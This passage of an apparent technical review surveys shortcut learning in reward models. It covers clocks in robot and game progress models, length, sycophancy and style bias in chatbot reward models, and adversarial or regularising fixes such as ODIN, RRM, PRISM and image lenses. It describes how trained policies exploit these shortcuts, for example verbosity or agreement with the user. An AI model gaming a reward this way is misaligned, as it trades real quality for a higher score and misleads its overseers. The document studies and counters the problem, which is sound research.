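With shuffled frames, the model detected more than twice as many falls as with ordered ones, so its scores were less likely to rise automatically. But five out of six of the falls it predicted were false alarms. It predicted a fall at about a quarter of the changes, when only a tenth were falls. With ordered frames, it predicted a fall at about 3% of the changes and was usually right.

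These figures don't isolate the effect of shuffling, because GVL also uses a different prompt and presents frames differently, and the comparison doesn't include GVL with ordered frames. The paired format changes both how much of the video the model receives and what kind of answer it gives. The camera view may matter too, since on a subset of moments filmed from a clear view, GVL's Macro-F1 was 0.553, almost the same as the 0.560 for ordered frames. The results show that shuffling isn't the best available way to use this model, but they don't contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that it helped Gemini 1.5 Pro.

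RynnValue-4B, the smaller of the two RynnValue models, had a VOC of 0.459 and a falling F1 of 0.235. Robometer-4B had a slightly lower falling F1 despite its much higher VOC. RynnValue-4B's scores don't just rise with time. The model detected 50.7% of the falls, about twice Robometer-4B's share, but only 15.3% of the falls it predicted were real.

That means RynnValue predicts a fall at about a third of all changes. Its low VOC may not mean that its scores track task progress rather than elapsed time, because scores that fluctuate at random would also have a low VOC. Its F1 for predicting falls is only a little above the 0.18 that a model would get by predicting a fall every time.

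The comparison with Robometer can't show what hiding time contributed, for the same reasons as the comparison of their policies. RynnValue's output also doesn't match the test well. It estimates the seconds remaining, and Liang and colleagues interpolated its estimates to one per second, which could blur a brief setback.

It would be more informative to run Huang and colleagues' ablated versions on the same videos, because those versions differ only in whether each clock was hidden. ReWiND was not among the 27 evaluators in the benchmark, so the benchmark's results can't show whether rewinding teaches a model to recognise a real drop.

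## Separating length and style from quality in language reward models

A reward model for chatbot answers can use length as a shortcut, much as a progress model can use an on-screen timer, because length is easy to detect and often predicts which answer people prefer. But a designer can't mask length like a timer, because it is a property of the whole text. Cutting every answer to 100 words would delete content, and padding short answers would add text that the model could recognise. A confident or flattering tone is just as hard to remove. So researchers let the model read the whole answer and try to stop length and style from affecting the score by correcting the score afterwards, isolating the shortcut inside the model, or changing the training data.

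### How strongly length affects scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference data. The models' scores correlated with answer length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. On WebGPT, the one set with human labels, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original language model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after training with the real reward model. These judges may also favour longer answers.

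The problem has since become less uniform. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured an average absolute rank correlation of 0.29 between score and length across 33 reward models available in 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. They had a language model expand correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477, then checked how often each version scored above a wrong answer of ordinary length.

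If length didn't matter, both versions would win equally often, but all five models had a statistically significant gap. The oldest did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but often picked the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

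### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. Huang and colleagues assume that the score $r$ of an answer $x$ is the sum of a sound score $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell)$$

To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve $\hat r(\ell)$ to the scores of many answers. At each length, the curve follows the scores of answers with similar lengths and gives less weight to outliers. The corrected gap between two answers is then

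$$\big[r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big]$$

The correction reduced the average correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The most successful variant, which first subtracted a fixed penalty per character, raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, though it made four of them slightly worse. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. However, a person has to name the feature to correct for and supply a way to measure it.

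The method's weakness is that it assumes answers of any two lengths have equal true quality on average. Singhal and colleagues point out that length can be a legitimate feature, because a longer answer may be more informative.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to reheat cooked rice. A 100-word answer explains that it is, if the rice was chilled quickly and gets hot all the way through. The alternative is a 300-word answer, which might repeat the same advice three times or might add how to cool the rice and how long it keeps. The reward model gives an undeserved 0.2 points per 100 words. Longer answers also tend to contain more information, which is worth another 0.3 points per 100 words on average. The fitted curve therefore rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, and the correction takes 1.0 point off the longer answer's lead:

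| What the longer answer does | True lead over the short answer | Lead in the model's score | Lead after subtraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeats itself | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Adds useful information | +0.5 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the full 1.0 point corrects the first comparison but makes the second one wrong. Subtracting only the undeserved 0.4 points would get both right, but we can't tell from the scores and lengths how much of the 1.0 point is undeserved.

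### Giving length its own output

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tackle the problem during training. Their reward model has two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's preferences through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and an added penalty separates them:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training examples. The penalty is lowest, at −1, when $r^L$ is perfectly correlated with length and $r^Q$ is uncorrelated with it. Another term, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the weights that produce the two outputs to use different directions in the model's internal representation. After training, the developers discard $r^L$ and use $r^Q$ as the reward. As with subtraction, a person specifies which shortcut to remove.

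The rank correlation with length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, at little cost in accuracy:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| ODIN, quality output only | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these test pairs, so always choosing the longer one would have been nearly as accurate as the ordinary model.

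ODIN is more balanced, but it still did worse than chance when the shorter answer was better. Judging from these figures, its quality output favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than people did. This is possible despite the near-zero correlation between its scores and length, because that correlation pools answers to many prompts. Scores could be unrelated to length overall and still rise with length among the answers to each prompt. Fein and colleagues raise the same concern about length corrections in general, because reward models are mostly used to compare answers to the same prompt.

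The discarded output helped in training. Chatbots trained with ODIN generally got better ratings from GPT-4 than chatbots that gave answers of about the same length but were trained with an ordinary reward model. In a small study, eight students also preferred the answers from ODIN-trained chatbots.

But the penalty on correlation has the same flaw as subtraction. In the rice example, longer answers are better on average, so a perfect quality score would correlate with length, and the penalty would push the model away from that score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. Separating length into a second output more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts, and so did balancing the training data by length.

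Fein and colleagues isolate length in a way that depends less on this assumption. They record the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. They then remove whatever part of a new answer's internal state $h$ lies along that direction before the model computes its score:

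$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Because both sets of answers are correct, the direction should mostly capture verbosity. Removing it narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. The same method reduced the models' bias against hedged answers, which had cut accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. It worked poorly for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Those biases don't seem to lie along a single direction. A person still has to identify each bias and supply contrasting examples.

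### Changing the training pairs

If longer answers win too often in the training data, the data can be rebalanced. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On another dataset the correlation hardly changed. Adding pairs in which the losing answer was a good answer to a different prompt worked better. On WebGPT this halved the correlation to 0.35 and slightly raised accuracy.

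*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a full method. It combines each prompt with answers borrowed from two other prompts, then labels the new pairs so that an answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one and two borrowed answers tie. For example, a 300-word answer about rice beats a borrowed answer when the prompt is about rice. When the prompt is about tax, the same answer loses to one written for that prompt and ties with another borrowed answer. Its length, bold text and stock phrases are the same in every pair, so none of them can predict the new labels.

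The procedure can produce 14 extra pairs for every original one, but most are too easy to be useful for training. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled half of them and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With the 700,000 original pairs, this gave them 2.4 million pairs in total. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its win rate on a test that adjusts for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, compared with 48.3% for ODIN.

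They also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred training answers. When selecting the best of several answers, their reward model chose ones with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a similar test with a planted sycophantic prefix. In that test, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points on test data like its training data, much more than a model that splits its internal representation into causal and non-causal parts did.

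RRM works without anyone having to name the shortcut, because shuffling the data breaks the link between preferences and any feature that depends on the answer alone. But sycophancy is agreement with what the user wrote, so it also depends on the prompt. Under another prompt, the same answer is just off topic, so the shuffled pairs contain no evidence against rewarding agreement. They also train the model to detect irrelevant answers, which is much easier than detecting a subtle error in a relevant one.

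*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) adds pairs that are closer in content. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify which qualities matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Rewriting can change length too. If the language model removes the storage advice from the good rice answer, the result is both worse and shorter, so the pair could still teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore also places the two versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The storage advice is now worthless, but the difference in length remains, and the model learns to give it no credit. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the two scores, the penalty for a tied pair is

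$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would encourage large gaps and is presumably a misprint.)

Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench with one base model, against 82.5% for RRM, and most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. With another base model, Crome's advantage was only about one point, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also altered test inputs in 23 ways, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and Crome did better than RRM on 21 of them. All versions with tied pairs beat a version without them.

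Crome uses a language model to list the qualities that the reward model should reward, so nobody has to list the shortcuts. The list of qualities is shorter than the open-ended list of shortcuts, but the result depends on which qualities the language model includes. If it omits one that people care about, no pair will train the reward model to reward that quality, and the tied pairs may train it to ignore that quality.

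### Handling several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut in a reward model can make another more harmful. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this happens when the model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. Once length stops raising the reward, training can push a chatbot towards sounding confident or agreeing with the user, which the paper identifies as the most likely replacements for length.

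In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) try to correct for several shortcut features at once. Their method, PRISM, uses a list of features chosen by people. It measures length and vocabulary variety with simple counts, and uses GPT-4o to rate features that can't be counted, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10.

PRISM changes training in two ways. Write $\Phi_j$ for the measured value of shortcut $j$. In place of the score gap $\Delta r$ between the preferred and the rejected answer, the Bradley-Terry formula uses

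$$\Delta r - \lambda_1 \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(\text{preferred}) - \Phi_j(\text{rejected})\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. If the two answers match on every shortcut, the sum is 1 and the model needs an extra margin of $\lambda_1$ to do equally well in training. If they differ greatly, the sum is near zero. Training therefore pushes the model harder to separate answers with similar shortcut values. A second penalty adds up the squared correlations between the score and each shortcut, much like ODIN's penalty on length.

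Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the features GPT-4o rates. If the second penalty applies to helpfulness as it does to the other features, training penalizes the reward model for tracking a quality it should measure.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing model. On the RM-Bench benchmark, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it was right on 90.6% of the easy comparisons and only 46.9% of the hard ones, in which the better answer has the plainer style. As with ODIN, a near-zero correlation overall didn't prevent style from outweighing quality when the two conflicted.

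Later methods also tend to start from a predefined list of attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases that its researchers chose, including length and the number of paragraphs, without retraining the model. *BiasReducer* (2026) adapts its corrections to the reward model but draws on a fixed table of attributes.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists what the reward may depend on. The reward combines an answer's scores on a written rubric, so it is less able to learn biases that the rubric doesn't represent. The weights on the rubric items can still be unsuitable. One such reward model learned from the preferences of Gemma, a language model that had been told to follow a written constitution. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution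 discourages it. Because the reward uses a rubric, a person can see this mistake and correct it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy made the ratings depend much less on whether users claimed to like the text being judged.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

Some recent methods generate the list of shortcut features themselves. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled text for simple features that predict the label. On RewardBench2, a newer set of human preferences, it found length, list items and formatting markers without anyone specifying them in advance. However, it can only find the kinds of features that the program can express. In the part of the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features reliably predicted the label. The researchers couldn't tell whether that part has no superficial cues or has cues that their features can't describe.

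A feature can predict the preferred answer without being a shortcut. In the safety questions, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which almost always marked the preferred answer. Refusing a dangerous request is often right, so the reward model should partly follow this cue, but it shouldn't reward an apologetic refusal of a harmless request. The search ran only on the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether any particular reward model uses these cues.

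*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the reward model's mistakes. For each of 50 pairs of answers, it uses language models to propose reasons why the reward model scored one higher. It keeps a reason only if the reward model's preference differed from the human judgment and if edits to the answers, tested in both directions, change the scores as the reason implies. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining reasons.

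A sample of 50 pairs has about a 60% chance of missing a shortcut that matters in only 1% of pairs ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). The comparison with human judgments can also miss shortcuts. If the human judges share the reward model's preference for length, they will agree with it on many of the pairs where length decided the score, and the method will discard those pairs as evidence.

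## Training an adversary to find and remove shortcuts

The automatic searches for shortcuts in text produce a list of features, which someone then has to remove. With pictures, one network can both find and remove shortcuts. This network is called an adversary because its goal opposes the model's: it is trained to make the model fail by editing each picture before the model receives it. The easiest way to do that is usually to erase whatever the model relies on most, which may well be a shortcut.

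Minderer and colleagues call their adversary a lens. They built it for networks trained on labels that a computer can generate automatically, as in the neighbouring-patch task where Doersch and colleagues discovered the colour-fringe shortcut. In a similar task called Rotation, the computer turns a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the angle. The network can do this by learning what objects such as dogs look like and recognising when they are upside down, but if the photograph has a watermark, it can learn to find that instead, which is easier.

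### How the lens works

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The lens $L$ takes a picture $x_i$ and outputs an edited version, $L(x_i)$.
2. The main network $F$ tries to predict the label $y_i$ from the edited picture, and training adjusts $F$ to reduce its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \sum_i \ell\big(F(L(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

3. Training adjusts the lens to reduce a different loss:

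$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \|x_i - L(x_i)\|^2$$

The minus sign makes the lens an adversary, because its loss falls when $F$ does worse. The second term, the reconstruction penalty, adds up the squared changes to the pixels. Without it, the lens could turn every image grey, and $F$ would learn nothing.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for editing an image. On one photograph of a dog, the lens changed the eyes and nose even at the highest $\lambda$ tested, 2,560, but did not change the legs until $\lambda$ was lowered to 320.

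For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Minderer and colleagues also tried a version that pushes $F$ towards the answer it gives the lowest probability. A progress model like the one for NetHack predicts temporal distance, which is a number, so it would need the first version.

The lens has 3.87 million parameters, compared with 23.51 million in the main network. Once trained, the lens needs no labels, so it can edit images it has never seen. A reward model would need the lens to do this because the clock is still on the screen when the agent plays.

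### What the lens did with planted and natural shortcuts

Minderer and colleagues first added shortcuts to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each shortcut, either a small arrow in a corner or colour fringes across the picture, revealed the rotation. After training $F$ on Rotation, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the object in each picture. The percentages below are for naming objects, because the rotation task was meant to teach $F$ about objects.

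| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without the lens | Accuracy with the lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.8% | Not reported |
| Arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Colour fringes | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the planted shortcuts had kept $F$ from learning much about objects. The lens recovered 92% of the accuracy lost to the arrow and 87% of that lost to the fringes. This is good evidence that the lens works in an easy case, where the shortcut appears in every picture, gives the complete answer and has nothing to do with the objects. A timer on a game screen is similar.

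The gains were smaller on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs and no planted shortcuts. Besides Rotation and the neighbouring-patch task, the researchers used Exemplar, in which the network matches altered copies of the same photograph, and Jigsaw, in which it works out how nine patches have been shuffled. The classifier received features from both the edited and the unedited picture in the main comparison, and from only the edited picture in the other.

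| Training task | No lens | Lens, both sets of features | No lens, single set of features | Lens, edited picture only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring patches | 40.2% | 42.1% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 38.2% |

(To keep the main comparison fair, they gave the classifier two copies of the features when there was no lens.)

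All these networks already used hand-designed countermeasures from earlier work, so the lens could only help by removing shortcuts that those had missed. It could also replace some of the countermeasures, such as randomly removing colour. With SimCLR, a newer training method with highly tuned countermeasures, the lens lowered ImageNet accuracy at every value of $\lambda$ tested, but it raised the average score on a separate set of 19 tasks from 48.8 to 51.5.

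Minderer and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ for each task and reported the one that gave the best accuracy at naming objects. Someone training a reward model would need a comparable measure to choose $\lambda$, such as the success of agents trained with that model, because choosing by prediction error would favour leaving the clock in.

### Easy features that belong to the task

The lens relies on the assumption that the features a network learns first are also the easiest for an adversary to attack. The CIFAR-10 test supports this, but removing those features doesn't necessarily improve the model.

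On Rotation, the lens hid watermarks and text, but also the heads and feet of animals. The images that a lens trained on ImageNet changed most, relative to one trained on video frames, all contained dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. Hiding such features may help general image recognition because it forces the network to learn less common ones too. But a reward model has only one task, and if the lens erases part of the task state, learning other features may not make up for it.

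In NetHack, dungeon level is both easy to learn and a real sign of progress. The game displays it as one or two digits below the map, on the same part of the screen as the turn counter. An invented example shows why the lens might erase both. Say that the counter takes up five characters and the dungeon level one, and that each changed character costs the lens $\lambda$. The lens tries to maximise the model's error minus this cost:

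| What the lens erases | Model's error after retraining | Result for the lens at $\lambda = 0.4$ | Result for the lens at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.1 | **0.1** | **0.1** |
| Dungeon level | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Turn counter | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Both | 3.0 | **0.6** | 0.0 |

At $\lambda = 0.4$ the lens scores best by erasing both the counter and the dungeon level, and at 0.5 by erasing neither. No value of $\lambda$ makes it erase only the counter, because once the counter is gone, the dungeon level becomes the model's most useful feature, and erasing it takes only a very small edit. With other numbers the lens could erase only the counter, for example if the dungeon level took up much more of the screen. But its objective only weighs how much an edit worsens the model's performance against how much it changes the screen, and neither depends on whether the feature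 is part of the task.

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, changed the penalty in a way that would help here. Their lens is for ordinary classifiers with human labels and consists of two networks. One produces a map $A$ of where to edit, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the other produces a replacement picture $R$. The edited version of picture $I$ is

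$$I' = A \cdot R + (1 - A)\cdot I$$

The penalty is $\max(\rho, \bar A) - \rho$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the map. The lens is therefore penalized only for editing more than a share $\rho$ of the picture.

In the NetHack example, letting the lens change five characters without penalty, with a penalty above 1 for each additional character, would make it erase the counter and leave the dungeon level alone (assuming that a partly erased counter still reveals the time). However, the designer would have to know how much of the screen the counter takes up. In one of Müller and colleagues' tests, the best value of $\rho$ was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the picture that the planted shortcut covered. Much larger values made the lens alter too much. Someone who knows the size of such a counter usually also knows where it is, and can mask it by hand.

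This lens worked well on small shortcuts. When a coloured dot indicated the category of each CIFAR-10 picture, accuracy on clean pictures was 28.5% without the lens and 70.5% with it, close to the 75.1% for a network trained on clean pictures. The lens did much worse with a watermark across the whole picture. A network trained to tell geese from pelicans got 52.4% right without the lens and 61.0% with it, compared with 78.9% after clean training. Müller and colleagues leave backgrounds and lighting to later work.

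Daylight is a clock of this kind. Minderer and colleagues' squared penalty is the same for dimming a 224 by 224 pixel image by a tenth of the full brightness range as for turning about 500 pixels from black to white. A lens might therefore leave changing daylight in the image but erase a small cup the robot is supposed to move.

### Checking the edits

One way to protect the task state is to check each edit before training on it. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), software proposes types of edit, such as replacing the background, and a validator (typically another AI model) rejects those that change what the label depends on. The method ranks the remaining edits by how much they change the model's output, then trains the model to give the same answer with and without them. Alavi proves that, in a simplified linear model, this removes shortcuts in order of their influence.

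The validator will sometimes accept an edit it should have rejected. In NetHack, that could be an edit that changes the dungeon level but keeps the original label, which would train the model to ignore dungeon level. Alavi works out how many such mistakes the simplified model can tolerate. Let $p$ be how often the real feature agrees with the label, and $q$ how often the one remaining shortcut does. The model still gets the right answer when the shortcut points the wrong way, provided the share of bad edits stays below

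$$\delta^* = \frac{p - q}{2p - 1}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.90$, the limit is 5.6%. If no shortcut remains, $q$ is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. So the validator has to be most accurate at the start, when most shortcuts remain.

If the training data contain no noise and the remaining shortcut predicts every label, a single bad edit can make the model ignore the real feature completely. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced accuracy to zero on the cases where the shortcuts predicted the wrong label. Standard regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, restored some tolerance for bad edits. Alavi's results are for classifiers, but they may also apply to models trained on time labels, since a clock predicts those labels almost perfectly.

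With edits generated by software, the method beat ordinary training on five of six image benchmarks, but it did worse than when the benchmarks' designers supplied exact edits.

### Keeping the unedited picture

Because the lens can erase useful information, Minderer and colleagues gave the final classifier features from both the original and the edited version of each picture. This is safe in their setting because the classifier learns from new labels, the names of objects, which a watermark does little to predict. The final stage of a progress model usually learns from time labels, so if it received the unedited features, it would rely on the clock in them and the lens would have no effect.

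The simplest solution is to give the reward model only the edited features. On ImageNet, these still do better on all four tasks than the features of a network trained without a lens. But if the lens has erased the dungeon level, the reward model can't use it.

As with handmade masks, the policy could still receive the unedited picture, but the reward model couldn't reward the agent for going deeper.

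A reward model could use both versions more safely if people labelled the task state, because elapsed time can't predict those labels perfectly. It may still predict them well, as it did in Zhang and An's repetition tasks, so the training recordings would need plenty of pauses and setbacks. With enough of those, the lens might not be necessary.

Müller and colleagues ran into a related problem during training. Once the lens had removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, so training no longer pushed the lens to remove it, and the shortcut came back. They reduced these swings by also giving the classifier an unedited copy of each picture, so that it kept using the shortcut. As a result, the finished classifier can still use a shortcut if one is present in its input. This did no harm in their tests with planted shortcuts, because the test pictures didn't contain them. In NetHack the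 counter is always on the screen, so a reward model trained this way would always need the lens to edit its input.

### Unlearning what differs before the task begins

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), like GAIfO in the NetHack comparison, rewards an agent for passing as an expert. Its reward model is a network called a discriminator. If $D(s)$ is the probability it gives that an observation $s$ comes from the expert, the agent's reward is

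$$R(s) = -\log\big(1 - D(s)\big)$$

The reward is 0.69 when the discriminator assigns a 50% probability that the behaviour is the expert's, and 2.30 when it assigns 90%. The discriminator is both the reward model and one of the two adversaries, and it can learn shortcuts too. As the agent improves at the task, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely increasingly on irrelevant differences.

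Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prevent some of this with two extra sets of observations, one from the expert and one from the agent, that differ only in irrelevant ways. They use the first ten frames of each episode, before anyone has had time to do much. If the discriminator can tell these sets apart, it must be using something irrelevant. Its training objective is to maximise

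$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A)$$

where $G$ measures how well it separates the expert's observations from the agent's, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ are the early frames. Whenever its accuracy on the early frames reaches 50%, the second term pushes it to unlearn whatever it was using.

They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. People had recorded 100 demonstrations, and each episode earned one point for every step on which the block was lifted, up to 200. A second version added a blue and a green block nearby that were irrelevant to the task.

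| Discriminator | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | About 165 | About 30 |
| With the early-frame constraint | About 155 | About 180 |

The ordinary discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, and it classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's. The agent did much better when its training episodes started with the blocks in the demonstrated positions, which confirms that these positions were the shortcut.

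The constraint wasn't enough by itself. Both discriminators trained on images with random changes to brightness, colour and cropping, and without those changes the constrained version scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. The number of early frames mattered less, since anything from 1 to 20 worked well.

This constraint would not remove a clock. A clock that starts at zero shows the same readings for the expert and the agent in the first ten frames, so it can't help the discriminator tell the two sets apart, and the constraint doesn't push the discriminator to unlearn the clock.

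If all episodes are equally long, a visible clock may not matter, because each clock reading is equally common in the agent's data and the demonstrations. In this respect, clocks are less of a problem for a discriminator than for a progress model. But Żołna and colleagues also end the agent's episodes early once it seems to be succeeding, to keep successful frames rare in the agent's data. If the agent's episodes end at step 50 and the demonstrations run to step 200, the discriminator can use a visible clock to identify three-quarters of the expert's frames with certainty.

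A designer could adapt the method by choosing different frames. For example, one set could show a robot standing idle early in a recording, and the other could show the same robot idle much later, with the task in the same state. The two sets would differ only in signs of elapsed time, such as a timer, a battery light or moving shadows. The designer would need to suspect that time was the problem but, unlike with masking, wouldn't have to locate those signs in the image.

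Discriminators can still rely on shortcuts. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained one on a table game in which a peg hits a ball. Training looked stable, with the discriminator right 55% to 60% of the time, but the agent played badly. The discriminator may have distinguished the expert from the agent just by the size of their movements.

### Limiting how much the discriminator receives

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, take a more general approach. They don't specify what the discriminator should ignore, but limit how much information it gets. An encoder $E$ turns each observation $s$ into a noisy code $z$, and the discriminator receives only the code. The constraint is

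$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big] \le I_c$$

The KL divergence measures how far the code for an observation departs from pure noise. If it were zero, every observation would produce the same noise and the discriminator could only guess. Training raises the penalty on information when the average divergence exceeds the limit $I_c$ and lowers it when the average is below. Peng and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 for the imitation tasks. This limit keeps the discriminator from separating expert and agent perfectly, since answering a yes-or-no question with certainty takes one bit.

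They used this to teach a simulated human figure to copy motion-capture recordings. The table gives the average error in the angles of its joints, in radians, over three training runs:

| Motion | GAIL | GAIL with the bottleneck | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
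| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The figure also learned to run by imitating a video, which it failed to do with plain GAIL. Gradient maps showed that the discriminator with the bottleneck responded to coherent patches around the runner, while the plain discriminator's response was more scattered.

Peng and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to how people use reward models. They learned a reward function in one maze, then used it to train a new agent in the mirror image of that maze. In the harder of two mazes, the average score was −0.2 with the standard method and 74.0 with the bottleneck. Some of this gain may have come from the noise alone, because a version with a noisy code but no limit on information scored 62.3. The results also varied widely between runs. Adding a second regulariser to the bottleneck, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, raised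 the score to 156.5, about the same as the expert's 153.2.

The bottleneck could make the problem worse when the shortcut is a clock. If a progress model has to predict the elapsed share of a recording from only one bit per frame, the best bit indicates whether the recording is in its first or second half. That bit reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1/12 to 1/48, so it explains 75% of the variation, and a clock supplies it exactly. Information about cups or dungeon levels would have to share the same bit. Żołna and colleagues make the general point that strong regularisation can intensify the problem when irrelevant features are easier to use than relevant ones.

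*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) uses a penalty that favours stable relationships to steer discriminators away from features that stop being predictive outside the training data. This penalty has a similar weakness. In a progress model trained on time labels, a clock's relationship with the label is at least as stable as any other feature's, so the penalty would not steer the model away from the clock.

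### Adversaries aimed at time itself

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no progress model in which anyone had tested the lens, the early-frame constraint or the bottleneck on a clock. NetHack would suit such a test because Bruce and colleagues' masked model provides a comparison. One could train a lens with the counter left visible, then check how well the agents explore and whether the dungeon level is still readable in the edited screens.

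*SEROA* (2026) uses an adversary to remove information about time from a classifier of encrypted internet traffic, which changes from month to month. During training, a second network tries to predict when each sample was recorded from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier learns to prevent this. When the representation was kept fixed afterwards, the adversary raised the classification score on later traffic from 64.4 to 67.9 out of 100. After further training of the whole network, a simpler version with neither the adversary nor one of the other components scored 74.7, compared with 72.1 for the full method.

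This kind of adversary needs labels for the feature it removes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes an adversary that needs the irrelevant feature to be labelled in the training data, which can be expensive. Time needs no manual labelling because the timestep of each observation is already known.

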